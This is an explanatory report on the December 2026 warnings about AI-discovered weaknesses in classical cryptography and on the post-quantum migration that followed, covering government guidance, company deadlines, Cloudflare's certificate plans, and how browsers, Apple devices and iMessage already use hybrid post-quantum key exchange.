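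The difference in audience explains most of the difference in tone. The NSA wrote its notice for the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, the networks that carry classified and military information. For them, a danger that is years away can already be serious. To use invented figures, suppose that a quantum computer able to break today's key agreement arrives in ten years. A defence ministry that needs five years to migrate, and must keep its files secret for 25, will still be using the old key agreement in year five to send files that must stay secret until year 30. Anyone who has recorded them can read them from year ten, so the ministry loses up to 20 years of secrecy. An online shop that migrates in two years and handles card numbers that expire within four loses nothing, because every card number in the recordings will have expired by year six.

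### What the NSA told operators to do

The guidance that came with the NSA's notice is much more specific than the joint call. Otto lists its main instructions, which are that operators should inventory their public-key algorithms, modernise the systems that issue and check certificates, decide what to do about equipment that cannot be patched, and move their TLS services to version 1.3 with approved settings.

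The NSA also told them to find and remove several encryption methods that it does not approve for national security systems. Matishak and Martin report that some of these are common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. The list shows only which methods the NSA does not want on its most sensitive networks, and the agency did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. Commentators nevertheless searched the list for clues to the undisclosed weaknesses.

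The agency suggested that systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum methods might use larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. A longer RSA key only makes sense for equipment that is waiting for an upgrade or a replacement, because a somewhat larger quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could still break it.

The guidance was urgent partly because it came out 30 days before a deadline. Under an existing rule, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The NSA warned that buying equipment without this protection could create lasting vulnerabilities and force owners to replace expensive hardware. It would have had good reason to remind buyers of the deadline in December even if no AI company had told it anything.

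The government had also been tightening its schedule since June, when President Trump signed an executive order on the transition. Reporters disagree about the deadlines it set. Otto writes that the order moved the federal deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin write that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, but must protect their most important systems by 2030 for key agreement and by 2031 for digital signatures. Their account is more detailed and would explain the 2030 date in Otto's.

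### Experts who urged calm

An NSA warning of this kind is unusual. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that he was "fairly surprised" to see it. He thought the work fell to system designers and that the public was not directly affected for now.

Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. He described the migration as a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency, according to Soghoian. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) likewise saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security company Huntress told Deutscher that the work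 needed to start now because there is a lot of it, particularly for older systems that are hard to update.

British officials gave similar advice. Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said the warning gave organisations with sensitive data or critical systems more reason to speed up the migration. For most users and systems, he recommended better overall security and "a measured approach" to it. This was the easiest official advice that day for an ordinary company to use, because it separated organisations that should hurry from those that should carry on with a plan.

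None of these outside experts claimed to know what the AI companies had found. They were calm because of the wording of the government's documents and general experience of how long it takes to turn a mathematical weakness into an attack. Those grounds are reasonable, but weaker than the grounds for dismissing the lattice attack, where outside cryptographers had the proofs and could estimate the required resources themselves.

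### Matthew Prince's posts

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, shared his company's announcement of the joint call on X at about 10:25 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday, going by the time encoded in the post's ID number. He added, "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." He wrote that Cloudflare had received a briefing, that it was "a big deal", and that he could not give all the details yet. He said organisations urgently needed to move to post-quantum standards, and that "post-AI" might be a better name for them.

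When another user asked which systems could be at risk, Prince replied that people should "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". This is advice about what to plan for and does not identify what Anthropic and OpenAI had found. It adds no work for organisations, since the migration replaces these methods anyway. It also does not contradict Cloudflare's post of two days earlier, *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe*, which was about the replacements.

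Other replies were harder to defend. When someone asked whether the new warnings meant that the encryption algorithms had been cracked after all, Prince answered, "There are things worse than that." This frightened people without telling them what to do. He later deleted the reply, but Landymore (2026) quotes it in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”*. About three and a half hours after his first post, Prince wrote in a more measured tone that "we're not doomed", that the researchers had been responsible and that there was time before anyone released the techniques, but that "this is no longer a drill".

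By then the backlash had started. Within about an hour of the first post, one user complained that nobody would act without actual evidence and that "fear mongering does not help". Paul Tassi, a Forbes contributor, supplied the phrase in Landymore's title on Thursday morning, about four hours after the calmer post. Landymore thinks Prince was using the moment to spread fear and build Cloudflare's standing as an authority on the new threat. Cloudflare's shares rose 15 percent on Thursday, the same day bitcoin fell sharply.

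Prince offered no evidence and his company benefited, but it is much less clear that he was exploiting the situation. The government had already confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries, so readers did not have to rely on him for the central fact. The rise in the share price is weak evidence of his motives, and his posts alone cannot explain it, because investors were also reacting that same Thursday to the NSA's warning, the joint call and Cloudflare's new migration deadline. As a chief executive with a product to sell, Prince should still have expected suspicion, and he could have avoided most of the trouble by repeating the agencies' assessment that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

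### Warning people before releasing the details

Landymore criticises Prince but accepts that it would be irresponsible to disclose too much before organisations have had a chance to protect themselves. People who find an ordinary software bug usually withhold the details at first too. They tell the manufacturer, which prepares an update, and the details come out once customers can install it. But no single manufacturer can fix a flaw in a widely used cryptographic method. Thousands of organisations have to act, which is too many to alert in secret. A public warning without details is the only way to get most of them to act while keeping the attack from people who would use it.

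The US government's warning was more useful than the placeholder page of 29 November because it told people what to move to. An organisation doesn't need to know which of its old methods has a flaw if it is going to replace them all with the same new ones.

A bank may only have enough money this year to upgrade either its customer connections or its internal certificates, and the best choice could depend on which methods have weaknesses and how much computing power the attacks require. Naming the affected methods would help the bank choose, but it would also show every other well-equipped research group where to look. With AI models that can do original mathematics, that might save an attacker much of the work. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government struck the right balance.

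Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argues that official silence leaves the public with incomplete and possibly wrong information, and that frightened organisations will attempt something like the Y2K upgrade of the late 1990s without the years of planning and testing. A rushed migration costs more and can take important systems down during the change. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk publicly, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. As he understands it, the people who know the findings have had to promise secrecy and risk losing access if they speak out.

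His criticism is strongest on independent checking. For the undisclosed weaknesses, the public has no assessment like CIRG's and depends on agencies and companies that all have their own interests. A panel could publish a judgement about urgency without naming any algorithm, which would help an attacker very little.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted closely with it about what to disclose and when. They also confirmed that these were the discoveries the government had referred to on 2 December.

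The companies said the weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics" and had always existed. An update can fix a mistake in one program's code, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every correct implementation of a method. The remedy is to migrate to a different method, or perhaps to use larger keys for a time. According to the companies, NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematical principles and do not share the weaknesses.

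They did not name the affected methods, describe how the attacks work or say how much computing power the attacks would need. Nor did they say how many weaknesses there are, or whether both companies found the same ones. They also chose not to publish exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot judge how promptly they reported them. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

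One of the few concrete details is that researchers at the two companies made their discoveries separately. If two laboratories could do this within a few months, a third might as well, and the companies noted that laboratories outside the United States also do research. Keeping the findings secret can therefore give people more time to prepare, but it can't be relied on for long. Both companies responded by moving up the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

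The remark that the weaknesses had always existed raises the question, which Soghoian asks, of whether the NSA, whose work includes breaking codes, already knew about them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that, and the companies' account neither supports the possibility nor rules it out.

The companies also defended the research. They test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The government seems to have been less sure. On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA had already shut down the laboratories' AI cryptography research, according to Soghoian, and had proposed rules for any research that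 continues, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings.

### Why the lattice papers were not the reason

A reader of that week's news would probably have concluded that Anthropic had found a flaw in post-quantum encryption, the government had become alarmed, and eight companies had called for an upgrade. Alspach wrote of Anthropic's disclosures and "the resulting responses from government and tech giants". Otto wrote that the NSA's advisory followed disclosures that weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Deutscher moved from the joint call to the lattice papers without mentioning that the agencies might have meant something else.

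Assuming that the warning referred to Anthropic's papers was an understandable mistake. The papers came out on Monday and the warning on Wednesday, both involved AI and cryptography, and Anthropic was connected with each. The agencies had not said which discoveries they meant. Matishak and Martin handled this better than most. They wrote on 2 December that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's research, and noted that it might not, because the NSA spoke of several companies and left its lattice-based standards unchanged.

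Anthropic and OpenAI settled the matter on 5 December by stating that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. Even without that statement, the call makes little sense as a response to the papers. The eight companies asked everyone to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible, and the main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are built on the lattices that the papers are about. If the lattice result had worried the companies, they would hardly have urged this move, and might have recommended waiting or using one of NIST's alternatives. A weakness in the older methods would explain the call much better.

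On 3 December, NIST made the two stories harder to separate. It began its statement by saying that recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA had both highlighted the need for the best available cryptography, but its assurance about the post-quantum standards referred only to Anthropic's research, which appears to mean the lattice papers. Soghoian observes that the assurance did not seem to address the private disclosures. NIST also said that it was reviewing whether its older, quantum-vulnerable standards were still adequate, and that it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring them. It posted the statement at about half past five in the afternoon on a page that, according to Soghoian, NIST did not link to from its home page or news pages, so many of the people who needed to tell the two stories apart are unlikely to have seen it.

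## Companies that brought their own deadlines forward

NIST had promised a faster timetable without giving dates, and the joint call set no deadline. The dates the signatories chose for their own systems are therefore a better guide to how urgent they think the migration is. Within a week of the lattice papers, Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to finish migrating in 2027. Google repeated its target of 2029, although its Chrome browser has a much earlier deadline for one part of the work.

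### Why Google and Cloudflare had chosen 2029

Google announced its 2029 target on 25 March 2026, and Cloudflare matched it thirteen days later (Ivezic, 2026, *Cloudflare Joins Google*). Cloudflare (2026) stressed that its target included authentication, meaning the signatures and certificates that prove who is at the other end of a connection. Cloudflare had previously concentrated on key agreement.

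Progress in quantum computing prompted both decisions. Google's and Oratomic's results on elliptic curves came out about a week after Google set its date. Google estimated that an attack would take minutes on fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits, while Oratomic estimated that it would need 10,000 neutral-atom qubits. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* explains why Oratomic's figure is so much lower. Qubits make errors, so a quantum computer must combine several physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit. Noisy superconducting machines, in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, need roughly 1,000 physical qubits for each logical one. Neutral atoms have many more connections and need only three or four, so 10,000 would make about 2,500 to 3,300 logical qubits.

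Cloudflare was also worried that improvements in hardware, error correction and software multiply. If each of the three halved the size of the machine required, an attacker would need one an eighth as large. Michael Osborne, the chief technology officer of IBM Quantum Safe, had said that attacks on a few high-value targets might be possible as early as 2029. Aaronson had warned that researchers might stop publishing their estimates, and Cloudflare's Bas Westerbaan wrote that this had already happened, since Google was keeping its algorithm secret. If he is right, the threat may be closer than the published figures suggest, which is a good reason to allow some margin.

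The two companies also changed their priorities. Most of the industry had started with key agreement because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. But the first quantum computers able to break keys will be scarce and expensive, and their owners will probably use them to break keys that give lasting access, such as those that sign software updates, rather than to decrypt one recorded conversation. Sharon Goldberg, a product director at Cloudflare, told Help Net Security that attackers would otherwise stick to cheaper methods, such as exploiting unpatched software and getting employees to click on malicious links.

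### What Cloudflare promised for 2027

On 29 September, Cloudflare's target for full post-quantum security was still 2029. On 3 December it moved the target to 2027. El Folio's *Cloudflare adelanta a 2027 toda su seguridad poscuántica* (2026) ("Cloudflare brings all its post-quantum security forward to 2027") attributes the change to AI's progress in mathematics, the US government's warning and the need to upgrade authentication as well as encryption.

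Cloudflare has set a deadline of the end of 2027 for making all its products and internal infrastructure "fully post-quantum". It will also require its critical vendors to protect its data with post-quantum methods. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) points out that the deadline does not apply to every website or browser, so Cloudflare could meet it while many visitors to its customers' websites still used the old methods.

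Cloudflare had already done much of the work. It enabled post-quantum key agreement on visitors' connections in 2022 and on its own connections to customers' servers, called origins, in 2023. By December, 73 percent of human connections to its network used post-quantum key agreement. Cloudflare announced in *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported* that it has also added post-quantum authentication between itself and origins.

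The main piece still missing is the certificate that a website shows its visitors, which Ferreira (2026), in *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*, describes as the second half of the shift. Putting ML-DSA into today's certificates would work but be bulky. A typical connection carries about five signatures, counting those in the chain of certificates and the one on the opening handshake. Five elliptic-curve signatures take about a third of a kilobyte, while five of the smallest ML-DSA signatures take 12 kilobytes.

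Cloudflare plans to use Merkle Tree Certificates instead, a format the IETF is still developing. The certificate authority, which vouches for a website's identity, checks that the applicant controls the domain, then adds to a log a record that links the site's name to its public key. A hash function turns each record into a short string, then combines the strings in pairs until a single string represents the whole log. The authority and another trusted party sign that string, and the browser downloads it in advance.

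When someone visits the site, the server sends only the strings needed to get from its record to the top. In a log of a million records, that takes 20 strings of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. If the browser uses them to calculate a top string that matches the one it already holds, the record is in the log. The server still signs the conversation itself, but it no longer sends the other large signatures with every connection. A browser that has not downloaded a recent top string needs a larger certificate that includes the signatures.

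Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue free post-quantum website certificates by the end of March 2027. In April the company had aimed for mid-2027, but by the end of September it was already planning to start early in the year, as Zorz (2026) reported in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*. The December announcement mostly affects later work, which Cloudflare now has to finish in 2027. In April, it had scheduled post-quantum authentication for Cloudflare One, its security service for company networks, for early 2028, and the remainder for 2029.

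### What the plan needs from other organisations

Cloudflare can't switch visitors to its new certificates until their browsers accept them. It has completed a pilot with Chrome but still needs approval before Chrome trusts its certificates. By September it had applied to four root programmes, which decide whose certificates a browser or operating system trusts. A rejection or a slow review would leave visitors with the old certificates, however quickly Cloudflare worked.

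The company has built its own certificate authority, described in *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), so it does not have to wait for another company to offer the new format. Ivezic lists other obstacles that are harder to avoid: the devices that protect an authority's keys, the forum where authorities and browser makers agree on rules, and the audits that an authority must pass, which extra engineers can do little to shorten.

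Customers' servers are the other large dependency. Cloudflare's product documentation warns that its protection covers a whole connection only if the other side supports the same algorithms. For example, a clinic might run its patient portal on an old server behind Cloudflare. A patient's phone might connect to Cloudflare with post-quantum key agreement and, later in 2027, a post-quantum certificate. But if the clinic's server supports only elliptic curves, someone who records the connection from Cloudflare to the clinic could still decrypt the patient's records with a future quantum computer. The clinic would need to upgrade its server even if Cloudflare had kept its promise.

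### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI set the earliest deadline for a complete migration. In their statement of 5 December, they said they were moving the migration of their own systems "from several years out" to the first half of 2027, and would finish critical systems earlier. They did not say which year they had previously planned for or which systems count as critical.

This deadline is informative because the companies know what the undisclosed weaknesses are. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The companies gave themselves up to seven months, which is consistent with that assessment. A June deadline would be of little use if they expected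 attacks within days, and they would probably have kept their old schedule if they thought the danger was a decade away. But the deadline is only weak evidence of when they expect attacks, because they may already be replacing their most exposed systems, and the two companies could not easily keep a slow schedule when they had just told everyone else to hurry.

They also have an easier job than a bank or a carmaker, because their systems are fairly new and they do not have millions of devices in the field with keys that nobody can change. But both rent much of their computing from large cloud companies. If "our own systems" includes rented ones, finishing by June depends partly on suppliers whose own migrations may end later.

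### Google, Microsoft and the signatories without a date

In August, before the December warning, Google's cloud business set a 2027 deadline for dealing with the risk from recorded traffic and further goals through 2028, according to *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone* (Mascellino, 2026). *Google Cloud sets 2029 roadmap for quantum-safe shift* (Mitchell, 2026) gives 2029 as the date for the whole roadmap. Google's 2029 date is the fair comparison with Cloudflare's new deadline, because the 2027 date is mainly about protecting data from later decryption.

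On 3 December, Adkins (2026) wrote for Google in *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography* that the sooner organisations switched, the safer they would be. The next day, the Google Cloud post *Moving to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) repeated the 2029 target and said there was no immediate crisis. It advised customers to start with their most critical areas because a complete migration may take years.

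Chrome is moving faster to drop the P-256 elliptic curve. On 15 March 2027 it will stop trusting certificate authority keys that use the curve, as Stephanie (2026) reports in *Google Chrome sets March 15 deadline for major cryptographic overhaul*. Dropping P-256 does not by itself make a certificate post-quantum. But other organisations have to meet this firm deadline, because Chrome will reject certificates issued after that day by any authority that still relies on such a key.

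Microsoft had been aiming for 2033, the latest of the published targets. On 8 December, *Tech giants accelerate post-quantum cryptography rollouts* (Irei, 2026) listed Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had moved their deadlines forward. The Google change could be to Chrome's deadline, or it could be one made after 4 December.

Amazon, Apple and Oracle, the three signatories missing from Irei's list, gave no date for their own systems in the joint call. They may have announced schedules elsewhere or kept them private. The timing affects Amazon's and Oracle's cloud customers, who cannot finish their own upgrades until their supplier has upgraded the parts it controls.

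| Company | Earlier target | Target after 2 December | Scope | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | "Several years out" | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier | Their own systems | Anthropic |
| Cloudflare | 2029 | End of 2027 | All products and internal infrastructure | GeekRadar |
| Google | 2029 | 2029, repeated on 4 December; on Irei's list of earlier deadlines | Google's whole migration | *Moving to post-quantum cryptography*; Irei |
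| Google Chrome | – | 15 March 2027 | End of trust in P-256 certificate authority keys | Stephanie |
| Microsoft | 2033 | Moved forward | Microsoft's whole migration | Ivezic; Irei |
| Amazon, Apple and Oracle | – | No date in the joint call | – | The joint call |

### The official timetable

NIST's existing plan is to deprecate the old public-key algorithms in 2030 and disallow them in 2035. Organisations may keep using a deprecated algorithm if they accept the risk, but federal agencies may not use a disallowed one to protect anything new. In NIST's November 2024 draft, the 2030 date applies to weaker sizes such as RSA-2048, while P-256 remains acceptable until 2035. A faster timetable is on the way, so organisations that planned around 2035 will probably have less time.

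Cloudflare now plans to finish three years before the first of these dates and eight years before the second. Google's target is only a year before the first. The government's dates are later partly because they have to suit agencies with old and specialised equipment, while a company only has to consider its own. But governments were already moving toward earlier dates before the AI companies' findings became public. In October, Ivezic's *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (2026) covered 24 jurisdictions and described regulators repeatedly choosing earlier dates. In early December, Australian agencies joined the American and British calls for faster adoption, according to Kovacs's *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

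### Whether the new dates are credible

Ivezic estimates that a realistic migration takes 5 to 7 years for a small enterprise, 8 to 12 for a medium one and at least 12 to 15 for a large one. He sells advice on migration, so he benefits if companies think it is long and difficult. His ranges nevertheless fit the two companies that have been most open about their schedules. Cloudflare began preparing in 2019 and would finish after eight years, while Google began in 2015 and would take about fourteen. Because both started so early, their deadlines do not show that a company starting now could finish by 2027. On Ivezic's figures, a medium-sized company that started in April 2026 would finish between 2034 and 2038.

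Cloudflare's target still looks tight. In April it estimated that moving to post-quantum authentication would take "years, not months", and in December it gave itself about thirteen months to finish. AI tools like CryptoLabe may help because they can search code much faster than people can, but they are less useful for work that depends on outside reviewers and suppliers. The deadline is therefore more believable for Cloudflare's own software than for changes that require a browser maker or vendor to act.

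Even if Cloudflare finishes on time, a substantial share of its traffic will probably remain unprotected. Just over 65 percent of human traffic used post-quantum key agreement in early April, and 73 percent did in early December, a gain of about one percentage point a month. At that rate, the share would reach roughly 86 percent by the end of 2027. A large software update could speed this up, but the last users to switch tend to be those whose devices no longer get updates.

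Those users also make it difficult to turn off the old methods, which affects everyone else's security. Suppose a bank has a post-quantum certificate, and an attacker has a quantum computer that can forge elliptic-curve signatures. The attacker intercepts a customer's connection and presents a forged certificate of the old kind. If the customer's browser still accepts old certificates because other websites need them, it will accept the forged one too, and the bank's upgrade will not protect the customer. Security engineers call this a downgrade attack.

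Chromium, the project behind Chrome, has proposed a partial solution in which a website tells the browser to require post-quantum security on future visits. Public logs of certificates would also help the bank notice a forgery. Neither fully protects a customer's first visit. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare fast-tracks post-quantum rollout as new research puts encryption on notice* (2026) adds a final task, replacing passwords and other secrets that the old connections may have exposed. An organisation that has installed the new algorithms but taken neither of these steps still has considerable work to do.

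The hardest cases are outside the technology companies. Goldberg said that governments, banks and telecommunications firms had made more progress than healthcare and consumer businesses. Cloudflare considers cars, utilities, satellites and consumer electronics the most exposed because they are difficult to update. For such equipment, Goldberg suggests sending its traffic through a tunnel, an outer connection with post-quantum encryption. This works well for a water company linking its pumping stations to a control room. It does not stop a device from accepting a forged update, because the tunnel only protects data in transit and does not strengthen the device's own signature check.

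Companies that hurry also risk breaking things. When Chrome turned on hybrid key agreement by default in 2024, some servers and firewalls dropped the connection because the browser's first message had become too large for a single packet. The fault was in old equipment built to handle only short messages, not in the mathematics. Engineers usually find faults like this only by trying a change on real traffic, so they prefer to start with a small share of users and expand gradually. A shorter schedule leaves less time for a gradual rollout.

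If a website stops loading, its owner can see the fault and go back to the previous settings. Faults that leak a key without interrupting anything are more dangerous, because they may go unnoticed for years. Hybrids limit the damage from such a flaw in key agreement, so companies can change key agreement quickly with relatively little risk. They have more reason to be careful when replacing the keys that sign software, because a mistake could prevent a device from accepting the update meant to fix it.

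Anthropic and OpenAI are starting with critical systems. Google recommends that its customers do the same and adopt hybrids and cryptographic agility. Cloudflare is offering its upgrades to all customers, including those on free plans, so it does much of the work for small businesses that use its network. For everything else, Cloudflare recommends making post-quantum support a condition of new purchases and working out in advance what would happen if an important supplier failed to upgrade.

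## Protections on phones and laptops that were already post-quantum

Some post-quantum protections had reached ordinary devices long before the lattice papers. On 30 November the technology news site Implicator published a guide that separated protections with a post-quantum layer from those that vendors had yet to upgrade. It listed web browsers, Apple devices, Signal and iMessage as already upgraded through routine updates.

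The vendors' documentation supports this, but the protection depends on the software version. Apple lists iMessage as protected from iOS 17.4 and macOS 14.4, and web browsing and email from iOS 26 and macOS 26. MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Groundbreaking' New Security Protocol for iMessage* (2024) reported that the earlier updates were due in March 2024. The later ones came out on 15 September 2025, according to Encryption Consulting's *Microsoft and Apple Advance Post-Quantum Cryptography Support in Upcoming OS Releases*. An iPhone XS cannot run iOS 26, so it has post-quantum protection in iMessage but uses elliptic curves alone when it opens websites in Safari.

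For other browsers, Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* lists Chrome 131, Edge 131 and Firefox 132, all from the autumn of 2024. Signal upgraded in two stages. On 19 September 2023, it announced a new way of starting chats, described in *Quantum Resistance and the Signal Protocol* (ehrenkret, 2023). Two years later it announced a way of renewing the keys during a chat, described in *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025).

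| Product | Version | Date | What gained post-quantum protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | Updated app | September 2023 | The start of new chats |
| iMessage | iOS 17.4, iPadOS 17.4, macOS 14.4, watchOS 10.4 | March 2024 | The start of a chat and its later keys |
| Firefox | 132 | October 2024 | Connections to websites |
| Chrome and Edge | 131 | November 2024 | Connections to websites |
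| Safari and most other Apple apps | iOS 26, iPadOS 26, macOS 26 | September 2025 | Connections to websites and other servers |
| Signal | Updated app, gradual rollout | From October 2025 | Later keys in new chats |
| Windows 11 | November 2025 update | November 2025 | Programs that choose to use the new methods |

### A hybrid connection in bytes

When someone opens a bank's website and both the browser and the bank's server are up to date, the two use a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768. It combines X25519, an elliptic-curve method, with the middle size of ML-KEM. Connell and Schmidt list the sizes of the ML-KEM parts, which are the same on the web as in Signal.

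1. The browser picks a random number and computes a 32-byte elliptic-curve value from it. It also makes a fresh pair of ML-KEM keys and keeps the private one. It sends the elliptic-curve value and the 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key, 1,216 bytes in all.
2. The server computes its own 32-byte elliptic-curve value. It then uses the browser's public key to wrap a random 32-byte secret in a 1,088-byte package, and sends back both, 1,120 bytes in all.
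3. The browser combines its random number with the server's value, which gives a 32-byte secret that the server can also compute. It then opens the package with its private key and takes out the other 32-byte secret.
4. Both ends join the two secrets and run the 64 bytes through a key derivation function, which turns them into the AES keys for the session.

An attacker who records the exchange and later breaks only the elliptic curve has 32 of the 64 bytes. The other 32 could take any of 2²⁵⁶ values, and a wrong guess produces a useless key. The same is true for an attacker who breaks only ML-KEM. According to slides from the 2026 security conference TROOPERS, engineers keep the elliptic curve because implementations of the new methods have not yet been proven over time.

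ML-KEM adds 2,272 bytes to the 64 that the elliptic curve needs. On a slow connection of 10 megabits per second, the extra data takes about two milliseconds to send, which nobody browsing the web would notice.

Both the device and the server must support the hybrid key exchange. According to Apple's *Prepare your network for quantum-secure encryption in TLS*, devices with version 26 software offer it automatically, but the server can choose an older method. The page then loads with the same padlock, so the user has no obvious sign that a future quantum computer could read a recording of the visit.

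An attacker cannot force this outcome by deleting the ML-KEM offer from the browser's message. The server signs a record of the exchange, and the browser would detect that the record did not match what it sent. Older signature algorithms are good enough here as long as nobody can forge a signature while the connection is being set up.

Some old servers cannot read the longer first message, a fault Chrome also ran into in 2024. Apple lets administrators turn on a temporary compatibility mode that retries the connection without offering the hybrid. It plans to remove this mode from a future version, which is sensible because an attacker who blocked the first attempt might use the mode to make a device fall back to elliptic curves alone.

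Users can check whether a connection is post-quantum. Cloudflare Radar's page tests the browser that opens it, and a separate tool on the page tests any website the user enters. Checking a connection to a bank takes both tests, because the browser and the bank's server must both support ML-KEM. Chrome's developer tools also show the key exchange method used for the current page. On a Mac with macOS 26, the command `nscurl --tls-diagnostics` followed by a website's address shows the method used for that site, and "X25519MLKEM768" in the result means that the connection was hybrid.

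### Apple, Windows and Android

Beyond the browser, version 26 of Apple's operating systems added post-quantum key agreement to the built-in VPN client, the Mac's SSH tool for logging in to remote machines, and the link between an iPhone and an Apple Watch. Apple also gave developers ML-KEM and ML-DSA for their own designs, but warns that sound algorithms are not enough and must be used in well-analysed protocols.

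Most apps on these devices needed no changes. Those that connect through Apple's recommended networking tools, URLSession and Network, get the hybrid by default. Apps that still use the older Secure Transport do not (NowSecure, 2025), so a fully updated iPhone may still have apps that use only the old methods. TLS 1.3 makes the hybrid possible, but a connection that uses only an elliptic curve has no protection against a quantum computer. NowSecure's description of the key exchanges in TLS 1.3 as resistant to quantum attacks is therefore less reliable.

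Encryption Consulting, which sells services in this field, calls post-quantum cryptography a default capability of both Apple's and Microsoft's systems, which is fair for Apple but overstates the protection in Windows. The November 2025 update made ML-KEM and ML-DSA available in Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025, but a program benefits only once its developer uses them. Windows users already had post-quantum protection while browsing a year earlier, because Chrome, Edge and Firefox include their own encryption code.

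Browsers on Android also include their own encryption code and update through the app store, so a phone whose maker has stopped updating Android can still get a browser that supports hybrid key exchange. For other apps, protection depends on both the system and the networking library each developer chose, so the Android version alone doesn't reliably show whether an app is protected. Cloudflare Radar's list of browser versions does not distinguish phones from computers, and its browser test is the quickest way for Android owners to check their own browser.

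### The share of web traffic protected

In the latest measurement, a Cloudflare figure that GeekRadar reported on 4 December, 73 percent of human connections used post-quantum key agreement. The share had passed half by late October 2025, when Cloudflare published an overview of the migration. It rose by roughly three percentage points a month over that winter, reaching 65 percent in early April, and has risen about a third as fast since. The faster growth came just after the release of iOS 26, which people who update promptly had probably installed by the spring.

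The figure covers only Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare has turned the hybrid on for every website it serves, so its protected share mostly depends on how many visitors have a modern browser or app. Elsewhere, many visitors with a modern browser will reach a server that does not support ML-KEM, so the protected share may well be lower.

It also leaves out Cloudflare's separate connection to the website's own server. The browser test doesn't check that connection either, as GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains. Cloudflare Radar charts the two connections in different units. For visitors it counts requests, and for the websites' own servers it counts the servers that support the hybrid, whether busy or idle.

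Cloudflare's two percentages can't be multiplied to find the share of traffic protected the whole way, because support counted by server can differ from support counted by request. If only one of ten servers supports ML-KEM but it handles 90 percent of the requests, support is 10 percent by server and 90 percent by request.

### How iMessage renews its keys

A chat can go on for years, and if one key protected all of it, a thief who copied that key from a phone once could read everything. Messaging apps therefore keep changing their keys, and the method they use to change them has to withstand a quantum computer too. Apple calls its design for this PQ3 and describes it in detail in *iMessage with PQ3*.

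Each device makes two pairs of keys, one for an elliptic curve and one for Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM. It signs the public keys with another key that never leaves a protected chip, uploads them to Apple's directory and replaces them regularly. When Alice writes to Bob for the first time, her phone fetches his public keys, checks the signature and creates two shared secrets, one with each method. It mixes them into a starting key that nobody can compute without both. Bob's phone can be off during this, because everything Alice's phone needs is in the directory.

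From then on, three mechanisms called ratchets change the key. Like the mechanical kind, they turn only one way.

- **Every message:** the phone derives a message key from the current session key, then replaces the session key with a new one computed from it. It deletes the message key after use. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, so a thief who steals the current key cannot recover the old ones.
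- **Every reply:** the two phones agree on a fresh elliptic-curve secret and mix it in. This adds only 32 bytes to a message.
- **About every 50 messages, and at least once every seven days:** the phones mix in a fresh Kyber secret. This adds more than 2 kilobytes, which is why Apple does not do it every time. Spread over 50 messages, the cost is about 45 bytes each.

This limits the damage if secrets are stolen. Suppose a thief copies all the secrets for a chat from Alice's phone just after message 100, then loses access to the phone but records everything she and Bob send. The thief can't read messages 1 to 100, because their keys no longer exist, but can read from message 101 until the phones mix in a secret the thief doesn't have. With an ordinary computer, the thief can read only until the next exchange of messages. If the thief later gets a quantum computer, they can use it to work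 out each elliptic-curve secret from the recording and read up to the next Kyber secret, at around message 150, but nothing after that.

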